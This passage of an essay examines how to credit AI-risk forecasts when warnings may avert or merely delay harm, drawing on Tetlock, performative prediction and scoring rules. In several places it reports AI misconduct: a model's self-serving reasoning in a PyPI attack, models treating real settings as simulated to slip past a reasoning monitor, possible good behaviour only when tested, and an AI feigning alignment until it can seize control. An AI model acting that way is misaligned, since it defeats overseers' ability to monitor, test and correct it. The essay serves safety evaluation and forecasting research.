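The example counts a disaster as averted if it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, but the disaster may only be delayed. Suppose the action was a one-year delay and nobody used the year to reduce the danger. The 200 worlds where it prevented a disaster before the deadline would all have one in 2031. Someone judging on the last day of 2030 would still see no disaster and calculate the same 25 per cent, but would be wrong about what the action had achieved.

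Now suppose that researchers use the year to lower the eventual chance of disaster from 80 per cent to 60. Of the 200 worlds, 100 escape disaster permanently and the other 100 only gain a year. The chance that the action permanently averted the disaster is then 100/790, or 13 per cent, about half what it seemed. A delay is still valuable because it gives everyone another year of life and a chance to find a better plan, but it isn't the same as averting the disaster.

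Anthropic's investigation gives some idea of what researchers can do with extra time. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality, so the company added one. It also found that more alignment training made models less prone to the self-serving reasoning seen in Mythos 5. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI attack because it relied on that reasoning and treated the internet as simulated. Researchers need time to find and fix failures like that one, and they can't catch up if a more capable model keeps arriving before they finish.

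In early results from a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the drop means. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

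Fewer attacks could mean that the danger is smaller or that it is better hidden, which is the problem of the averted harm on a small scale. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares this problem to the case of Lance Armstrong, a cyclist who seemed unusually clean while rivals failed drug tests, but turned out to have run a more sophisticated doping operation than theirs. He also compares an AI that behaves well only until it can take control to King Lear's daughters, who were loving until he gave them the kingdom.

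Time helps most when engineers can find out why something failed. NASA traced the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?* criticises AI companies for just retraining a model until the bad behaviour is rare. In September, Anthropic went well beyond that by rerunning the incidents and studying the models' internal activity, but it still found no single root cause. Until researchers can explain why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did, they can't be confident that a stronger model won't reason the same way, and it is hard to say how much of the danger the extra time has removed.

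### A dose raised step by step

People often dismiss warnings about AI because earlier ones came to nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* answers them with a story. A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. He ignores the same warning at 250 milligrams and at 500, and is fine each time. He then decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

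Alexander hears the same reasoning about AI from people who say that researchers worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, and now 10²⁵. He replies that each warning was of a small chance. If the risk at each step is 2 per cent under one theory and zero under another, someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5 per cent chance of being right after three safe steps.

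Alexander's argument doesn't apply to every repeated warning. He imagines a character called Penny Panic, who announces before each election that a Republican victory will end democracy. If she puts the chance at 90 per cent and is wrong three times, anyone who first gave her even odds of being right should lower that to about one in a thousand. There is also no reason for the danger she describes to grow from one election to the next, whereas a drug gets more toxic as the dose rises.

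Safe steps can make it less likely that a danger exists while making the next step riskier. Suppose a patient raises his dose of a drug by 100 milligrams at a time. There is a 50 per cent chance that the drug is harmless, and otherwise the lethal dose is equally likely to be any multiple of 100 milligrams up to 1,000. The first 100 milligrams carry a 5 per cent risk. Once the patient has safely reached 500, the chance that the drug has a lethal dose in this range has fallen from a half to a third. But if it has one, it must be one of the five remaining doses, so the next step carries a 6.7 per cent risk, which is higher than the risk of the first.

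If Anyone Builds It's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes how OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible and relied on sensors to detect any weakening of the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensor readings changed permanently. Nobody at OceanGate recognised this as an emergency. The next few deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. The safe dives were weak evidence that the next would be safe, because each put more strain on the same hull.

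### Lists of failed prophecies

Another way to choose a starting belief is to ask how often such warnings have come true. Landau-Taylor lists a century of predicted apocalypses, from air war and nuclear fallout to overpopulation and pollution, and civilisation has survived them all. His best example is from 1932, when Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The war came, with the bombing Baldwin feared, and killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people. It was a horror on the scale of the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets, but it did not end civilisation. Preventive action can't explain why Baldwin's prediction failed, because the war he expected to cause the disaster took place.

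Some cases are even more clearly false alarms. Smithsonian Magazine describes the panic over a comet in 1910, and the "Dark Day" in New England, when the sky blackened and members of the Connecticut legislature moved to adjourn in case the world was ending. Abraham Davenport asked for candles instead, so that if judgment came it would find him at work. Nothing anyone did could have prevented the end of the world.

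But Landau-Taylor also counts pollution among the failed apocalypses, citing smog, acid rain and ozone-destroying gases as problems now mostly solved. By his own account, most wealthy countries ordered industry to clean up in the 1970s. He reasonably takes this as proof that an industrial society can handle such problems, but it doesn't prove that the people who warned about them were wrong. The same is true of the famine warnings that spurred farm research.

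The estimate depends heavily on how past warnings are sorted into false alarms and averted harms. Suppose ten past warnings all ended quietly. Someone who counts them all as false alarms might give an eleventh a 5 per cent chance of being right, and in the worked example would then put the chance that action averted the disaster at about 2 per cent. If they instead found that four of the ten were averted harms, they might start at 40 per cent and end at 19. But most of the averted harms were much smaller than the end of civilisation. Acid rain, for example, did not threaten human extinction, so counting it as an averted harm should raise the starting belief far more for warnings of serious damage than for warnings of extinction.

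### What survivors can't count

Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any list of past warnings will contain none, whatever the true risk. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* connects this with the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people underestimate the risk of disasters that would have left nobody to observe them.

If 100 civilisations ignore asteroids and each has a 10 per cent chance of destruction, about 90 will survive. If each has a 90 per cent chance, about ten will. In both cases, every survivor has a perfect safety record and hears only from others with the same record. The survivors can't tell which risk they ran unless they know how many civilisations were destroyed.

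Survivors seem able to learn something from their own survival. A man who eats an unfamiliar mushroom and wakes up the next morning has learned something about the mushroom, even though he couldn't have lived to learn that it was deadly. Some people conclude that survivors can learn nothing this way, because they could never have observed the alternative. On that view, if the disaster in the worked example were extinction, belief in the forecast would stay at 50 per cent instead of falling to 38.

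He would learn more from a mushroom that made only some people ill, because he could compare them with those who stayed well. Similarly, astronomers can count asteroids too small to destroy a civilisation and use that count to estimate how often larger ones come. Break-ins by AI agents are also useful evidence, because people survive them and can count them.

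## How can forecasts be written so that credit can be judged later?

In the early 1980s many American liberals feared that President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism. Conservatives thought the Soviet Union would never change, though the West could contain it. Gorbachev's reforms surprised both sides. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, the psychologist Tetlock recalls that nearly everybody still felt they had been right. Conservatives said that American pressure had driven the Soviets to transform, and took credit for something they had thought impossible. They may have been right about the pressure, but they hadn't said beforehand what it would achieve, so nobody could check. People who warn about AI can still say what they expect safety efforts to achieve, because most of the dates in their forecasts haven't arrived.

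### How experts defend a failed forecast

Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting some 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the resulting book, Collins explains that for each question an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. They barely did better than giving every outcome a one-in-three chance, and they did worse than simply assuming the recent past would continue. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts.

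Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds after a surprising result, as a share of the change their own earlier probabilities implied. Experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, made 59 per cent of that change, while those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, made 19 per cent and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. If an expert's earlier probabilities implied that confidence in a theory should fall from 80 per cent to 50, a typical fox would stop at about 62 and a typical hedgehog at about 74.

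Experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had been almost right. Some who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian within five years pointed to the hardliners' attempted coup in 1991. Others said only their timing was off. Still others said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry.

Tetlock accepted that any of these defences might be valid in a particular case. But he found that experts used them more when they had been more confident, and that those who relied on them tended not to change their minds. Almost none of them excused a rival's failed forecast as a near miss. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defences, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

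A forecaster can fairly claim to have been "almost right" if there is separate evidence of how close the event came to happening, and if they would accept the same evidence from an opponent. For example, a river that rises to 3.9 metres behind a four-metre dyke is a near miss regardless of who predicted the flood.

A forecaster can fairly blame a miss on timing only to the extent that the original forecast allowed for a later date. Some honest forecasts take decades to judge. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts about national borders and nuclear-armed states that experts made in 1988 and 1997, and the last of them could not be fully judged until 2022. But those questions had deadlines from the start, whereas some of Tetlock's hedgehogs asked for more time only after they had failed. Collins notes that their views differed so much that only a few of them could be right in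 the long run.

"The right mistake" can justify a decision without justifying the forecast behind it. If a dyke costs one million euros and would prevent ten million euros of damage, the council should build it whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. A hydrologist who believes the chance is 20 per cent but announces 80 per cent has given the council a false forecast, even though building the dyke is the right decision.

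Forecasters who say that people averted the harm are using a type of defence that Tetlock lists, that the conditions for the forecast were never met. This defence is legitimate if the forecaster named the conditions. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives an example of a forecast that doesn't name them: "All else equal, if we go down path x, this outcome might happen." Outside a laboratory all else is never equal, so the forecaster always has an excuse. "Might happen" can also mean anything from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance, and "a distinct possibility" anything from 20 to 80 per cent, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*.

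### When the forecast changes the outcome

A precise forecast can still look wrong because people respond to it. In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction. They studied what happens when someone keeps updating a model with data its earlier predictions have affected.

In the river town, people lay more sandbags when the announced risk is higher, so an announced risk of *p* leads to a true risk of 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the hydrologist starts by announcing 80 per cent and then each year announces the true risk from the winter before, the next three figures are 32, 61 and 44, and they gradually settle at 50. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction that no longer needs updating "performatively stable". But if the council puts up a temporary barrier whenever the announced risk is 50 per cent or more, the figures alternate between 80 and 5 for ever,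 and the hydrologist is badly wrong every winter despite learning from the one before.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified version based on Covid-19. In it, officials order social distancing if the published probability of a large outbreak is above one half. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. As with the dyke that is either built or not, no single published probability can be accurate. Publishing 90 per cent makes the true probability zero, and publishing 10 per cent makes it 100 per cent.

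A pair of conditional forecasts also works here. The forecaster publishes one forecast of 100 per cent without distancing and another of zero with it. Officials then order distancing, and both forecasts are correct.

The solution works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the named condition. If the forecast of 100 per cent also frightens people into staying at home, the risk without an official order falls below 100 per cent. The forecaster then has to include people's own caution in the condition. For AI, "if no government passes a law" is probably too narrow, because a warning might also lead one company to delay training or another to hurry.

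Conditional forecasts can also show what people disagree about. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that estimates of AI risk differ so much partly because some forecasters assume strict regulation and others don't. Suppose two people agree that the chance of disaster is 60 per cent if governments do nothing and 5 per cent if they act. The first thinks governments are 90 per cent likely to act, so her overall estimate is about 10 per cent. The second thinks they are only 20 per cent likely to act, so his is 49 per cent. They disagree only about whether governments will act, though their overall estimates make them look like a sceptic and an alarmist.

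### The forecast that nobody can score

If a forecaster predicts what will happen with and without an intervention, only one of the two forecasts can be checked. If officials order distancing, nobody finds out whether the outbreak would have come without it. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can exploit this.

The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose drug A cures half of patients and drug B a quarter, and a doctor prescribes whichever drug has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A and the average score is 0.25, because A's results are as hard to predict as coin tosses. If the forecaster claims that A cures only 20 per cent, the doctor switches to B and the average score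 improves to 0.19. Half as many patients recover, and the lie isn't discovered because no patients take A.

Someone who forecasts a 90 per cent chance of disaster if there is no pause is in a similar position. If the pause happens, exaggerating that figure does not hurt the forecaster's score, yet the figure determines how much harm the pause seems to have averted. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule rewards honesty in every such situation, even when the condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome.

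Choosing actions partly at random can solve the problem. The doctor could use the favoured drug nine times in ten and draw lots to decide who gets the other. Dividing each result by the probability of the drug that produced it corrects for the unequal numbers, so a result from the rarer drug counts nine times as much as one from the favoured drug. The honest forecaster's expected total is 0.25 for A plus 0.19 for B, or 0.44, whichever drug the doctor prefers, while the liar's is 0.53. Boeken and colleagues credit this method to a 2011 paper by Chen and others.

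Regulators could randomly choose which AI companies must follow a new rule first, if all of them will have to follow it within a year. Nobody should randomize whether to prevent a catastrophe. With only five companies to compare, luck could still produce much of the difference between those that start earlier and those that start later.

Another method is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out. The liar would then lose money, because fewer patients recover on B. But any pair of forecasts that leads the doctor to choose A earns the same amount, so someone who says that A cures 99 per cent of patients earns as much as someone who says 50. This is good enough for choosing a drug, but poor for judging credit, which depends on the probabilities themselves.

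### Markets and sealed envelopes

A decision market lets people bet separately on what will happen under each possible decision. For AI, one contract might pay out if there is a serious incident after a pause, and another if there is one without a pause. Once the decision is made, the market refunds bets on the option not chosen. Those bets are never scored, so the problem of telling an averted risk from a wrong forecast remains unless the decision is sometimes made at random.

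Prices can also mislead when decision-makers know more than traders. If traders expect a company to pause only after finding something alarming, incidents may look more likely with a pause than without one, even if every pause makes them less likely. The contracts would have to specify who decides whether to pause, when, and on what evidence.

A public market can also influence the decision it is supposed to inform. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) describes how, on the betting site Polymarket, the odds of Joe Biden leaving the 2024 presidential race rose from about 19 per cent before his June debate to about 50 per cent the next day. Donors, party figures and journalists then reacted to the odds as well as to the debate. Nechepurenko says the evidence for such effects is mixed, but notes that the most visible market of that election was also the least accurate. A famous market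 on an AI pause might therefore be influential but inaccurate.

Officials could instead read only some forecasts, chosen at random, and leave the rest sealed. Researchers would later open the sealed ones to see how accurate the forecaster is when nobody can act on the forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) includes a design for a related kind of AI, a "counterfactual oracle". Sealing works for frequent, minor questions, such as how many security alerts a company will have next week. It is hard to defend for a warning that might save lives, and of little use if officials have already heard the warning elsewhere.

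Predicting precursors is more practical. During the pandemic, some researchers forecast only a short way ahead because new rules would have little time to affect the results. An AI forecaster could predict how often the next model will exceed its permissions in a fixed test three months from now. Dozens of such predictions would build a record long before the main deadline.

The best precursors for judging credit are those the safety measure can't suppress. A dyke reduces the number of flooded homes but not the height of the river, so a hydrologist should predict the river's height. For AI, the equivalent is what an agent tries to do in a sealed test with its external safeguards switched off. If researchers count only successful break-ins, good safeguards will make a reckless agent look harmless.

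### A medical score that works and looks broken

Doctors face this problem whenever they use a score to decide whom to treat. In an invented example, a score correctly assigns a 20 per cent risk of a heart attack to 1,000 untreated patients and a 10 per cent risk to another 1,000. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that lowers their risk to 8 per cent.

The high-risk group has 80 heart attacks instead of 200, so the score now seems to overstate the group's risk by a factor of 2.5. It also seems to rank patients badly. A standard measure of ranking is the chance that a patient who has a heart attack had a higher score than one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. This falls from 0.60 to 0.47, slightly worse than tossing a coin. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a score that had prevented 120 heart attacks.

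van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the opposite can happen too. In their example a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It uses tumour growth to predict who will live longest, and treats only them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the score looks at least as accurate as before.

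A drop in how accurately the score ranks patients is therefore a sign of success if the hospital had treated nobody and began treating high-risk patients, but a sign of harm if it had treated everybody and stopped treating low-risk patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a score's probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it, using it has made no difference to patients. Their proofs cover a simple case, in which the score depends on one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

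Doctors can avoid this problem by predicting each patient's risk with and without the drug, and by testing the risk score in a trial. If researchers randomly choose which clinics use the score, the other clinics show what would have happened without it, and researchers can compare the number of heart attacks instead of grading predictions. AI forecasters rarely have such a comparison group. Even so, a government that chose its AI advisers purely by their accuracy would make the hospital's mistake, because it would tend to prefer advisers whose warnings nobody had acted on.

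### Is January 2028 a fair deadline?

Valentine's post, which asked how to tell a distorted forecast from a self-defeating one, also proposed a checkpoint in January 2028. If the situation then felt "basically like it does today", meaning mid-2025, people worried about AI should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price, which investors use because they know they will be tempted to hold on.

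Committing in advance is a good answer to the excuses Tetlock recorded, but the commitment needs a specific condition. Valentine admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today" and asked readers for suggestions. If the phrase refers to what AI can do, the condition will almost certainly not be met. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index in November 2026 was 24 points above GPT-5's, a larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the phrase refers to visible catastrophe, January 2028 may well feel like 2025 to most people, including many who will still be sure that disaster is close.

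Commenters mainly objected that the date was too early. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and that few expected anything terrible by 2028. Another suggested a checkpoint in 2032 or 2034, because companies probably couldn't keep increasing computing power so quickly after about 2030. Valentine replied that waiting a decade could mean a lot of pointless suffering, and that people might then find new reasons not to reconsider.

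Both sides have a point, because the right date for judging a forecast depends on the forecaster. Suppose a reader thinks a fast forecast of AGI and a slow one, which rules it out before 2040, are equally likely to be right. If the fast forecaster gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 and it doesn't, the reader's confidence in the fast forecast should fall only from 50 per cent to 44. If the fast forecaster gave it 65 per cent, confidence should fall to 26.

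The deadline has become a fairer test of one group since Valentine proposed it. In the AI Futures Project's November update, every contributor expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If there is no such researcher by January 2028, and there has been no substantial deliberate slowdown, they should lose a good deal of credibility, while someone who has said 2035 all along should lose very little.

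Valentine cared more about whether distress was distorting people's judgement than about dates. If it was, forecasts of powerful AI should keep turning out too early on average, though Valentine thought this would be a slow and noisy test. In the 18 months that Todd examined, AI experts mostly made the opposite error and underestimated progress. That is evidence against the idea that distress has made their timelines too short, but it is little help in judging whether distress has made them overestimate the danger.

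Commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028* also suggested more specific things to watch. One would be reassured if AI research slowed even though programmers everywhere were using better and better AI tools. So far METR has found the reverse at Anthropic. Another commenter would expect slower progress if companies were unwilling in 2027 or 2028 to start building training systems that draw five gigawatts.

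In the mid-2000s, a third commenter predicted superintelligence between 2035 and 2045. By about 2018 he had moved away from that forecast because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, but GPT-3.5 brought him back to it. He promised to change his mind again if AI was still stalled in 2035. Each forecaster should set a date like this, perhaps the date by which they thought half of the event's total probability would have passed. A shared deadline is simpler, but it is harsher on forecasters who predicted early dates than on those who predicted late ones.

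### What a good AI forecast could look like

All probabilities in the example forecast below are invented. The named safety measure is a law like the one Amodei wants, which would make a company wait 60 days before using a new frontier model in its own research.

| Part of the forecast | Wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An AI agent acting outside its instructions causes at least ten deaths or one billion dollars of damage, as judged by a panel named in advance |
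| Condition 1: no such law by July 2027 | 12 per cent by the end of 2028, 30 per cent by the end of 2030, 40 per cent by the end of 2035 |
| Condition 2: the law takes effect by July 2027 | 9 per cent by the end of 2028, 20 per cent by the end of 2030, 30 per cent by the end of 2035 |
| Precursor | By the end of 2027, with external safeguards off, the best models exceed their permissions in at least one in 20 runs of a sealed test. The chance is 70 per cent if the forecaster is right about the danger and 20 per cent if not |
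| Expected effect on speed | A company's next model is ready 15 to 40 days later than in a schedule it gave an outside evaluator before the law passed |
| Expected effect on safety | Agents at companies under the law break into a third fewer systems per million hours of work than agents at the others |

To measure the effect on safety, the law would apply to a randomly chosen half of the companies six months before the rest. The evaluator would keep a dated copy of the forecast, because Tetlock found that many experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

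The forecast names one outcome without describing how it happens, because detail can distort people's estimates. Collins reports that in one of Tetlock's exercises, experts' probabilities for whether Canada would break up first added up to 100 per cent. When Tetlock divided the possibilities into detailed scenarios, the total rose to 158 per cent on average and to 209 per cent among "foxes", his term for experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory. A reader who imagines ten detailed routes to an AI disaster may overestimate the danger in the same way.

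The two conditional forecasts also limit how much credit the law can be given. If it takes effect and no disaster comes by the end of 2030, the forecaster can't say that the law probably prevented one. She put the chance of avoiding disaster at 70 per cent without the law and 80 per cent with it. Assuming the law never causes a disaster, the chance that it made the difference is one in eight. Anyone who wanted to claim more for the law would have to announce a larger gap between the two figures, and defend it when the results of the sealed test and the draw came in.

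Several results would count against the forecaster. If the sealed test finds hardly any violations by the end of 2027, she is probably wrong about the danger. If the next models arrive on schedule, the law didn't slow the companies. If companies under the law have as many break-ins as other companies, and the others haven't copied their safeguards, the law didn't make agents safer during those six months. And if there is no law and no disaster by the end of 2030, she can say that the disaster is only late, but her figures leave only a one-in-seven chance of a disaster in the following five years.
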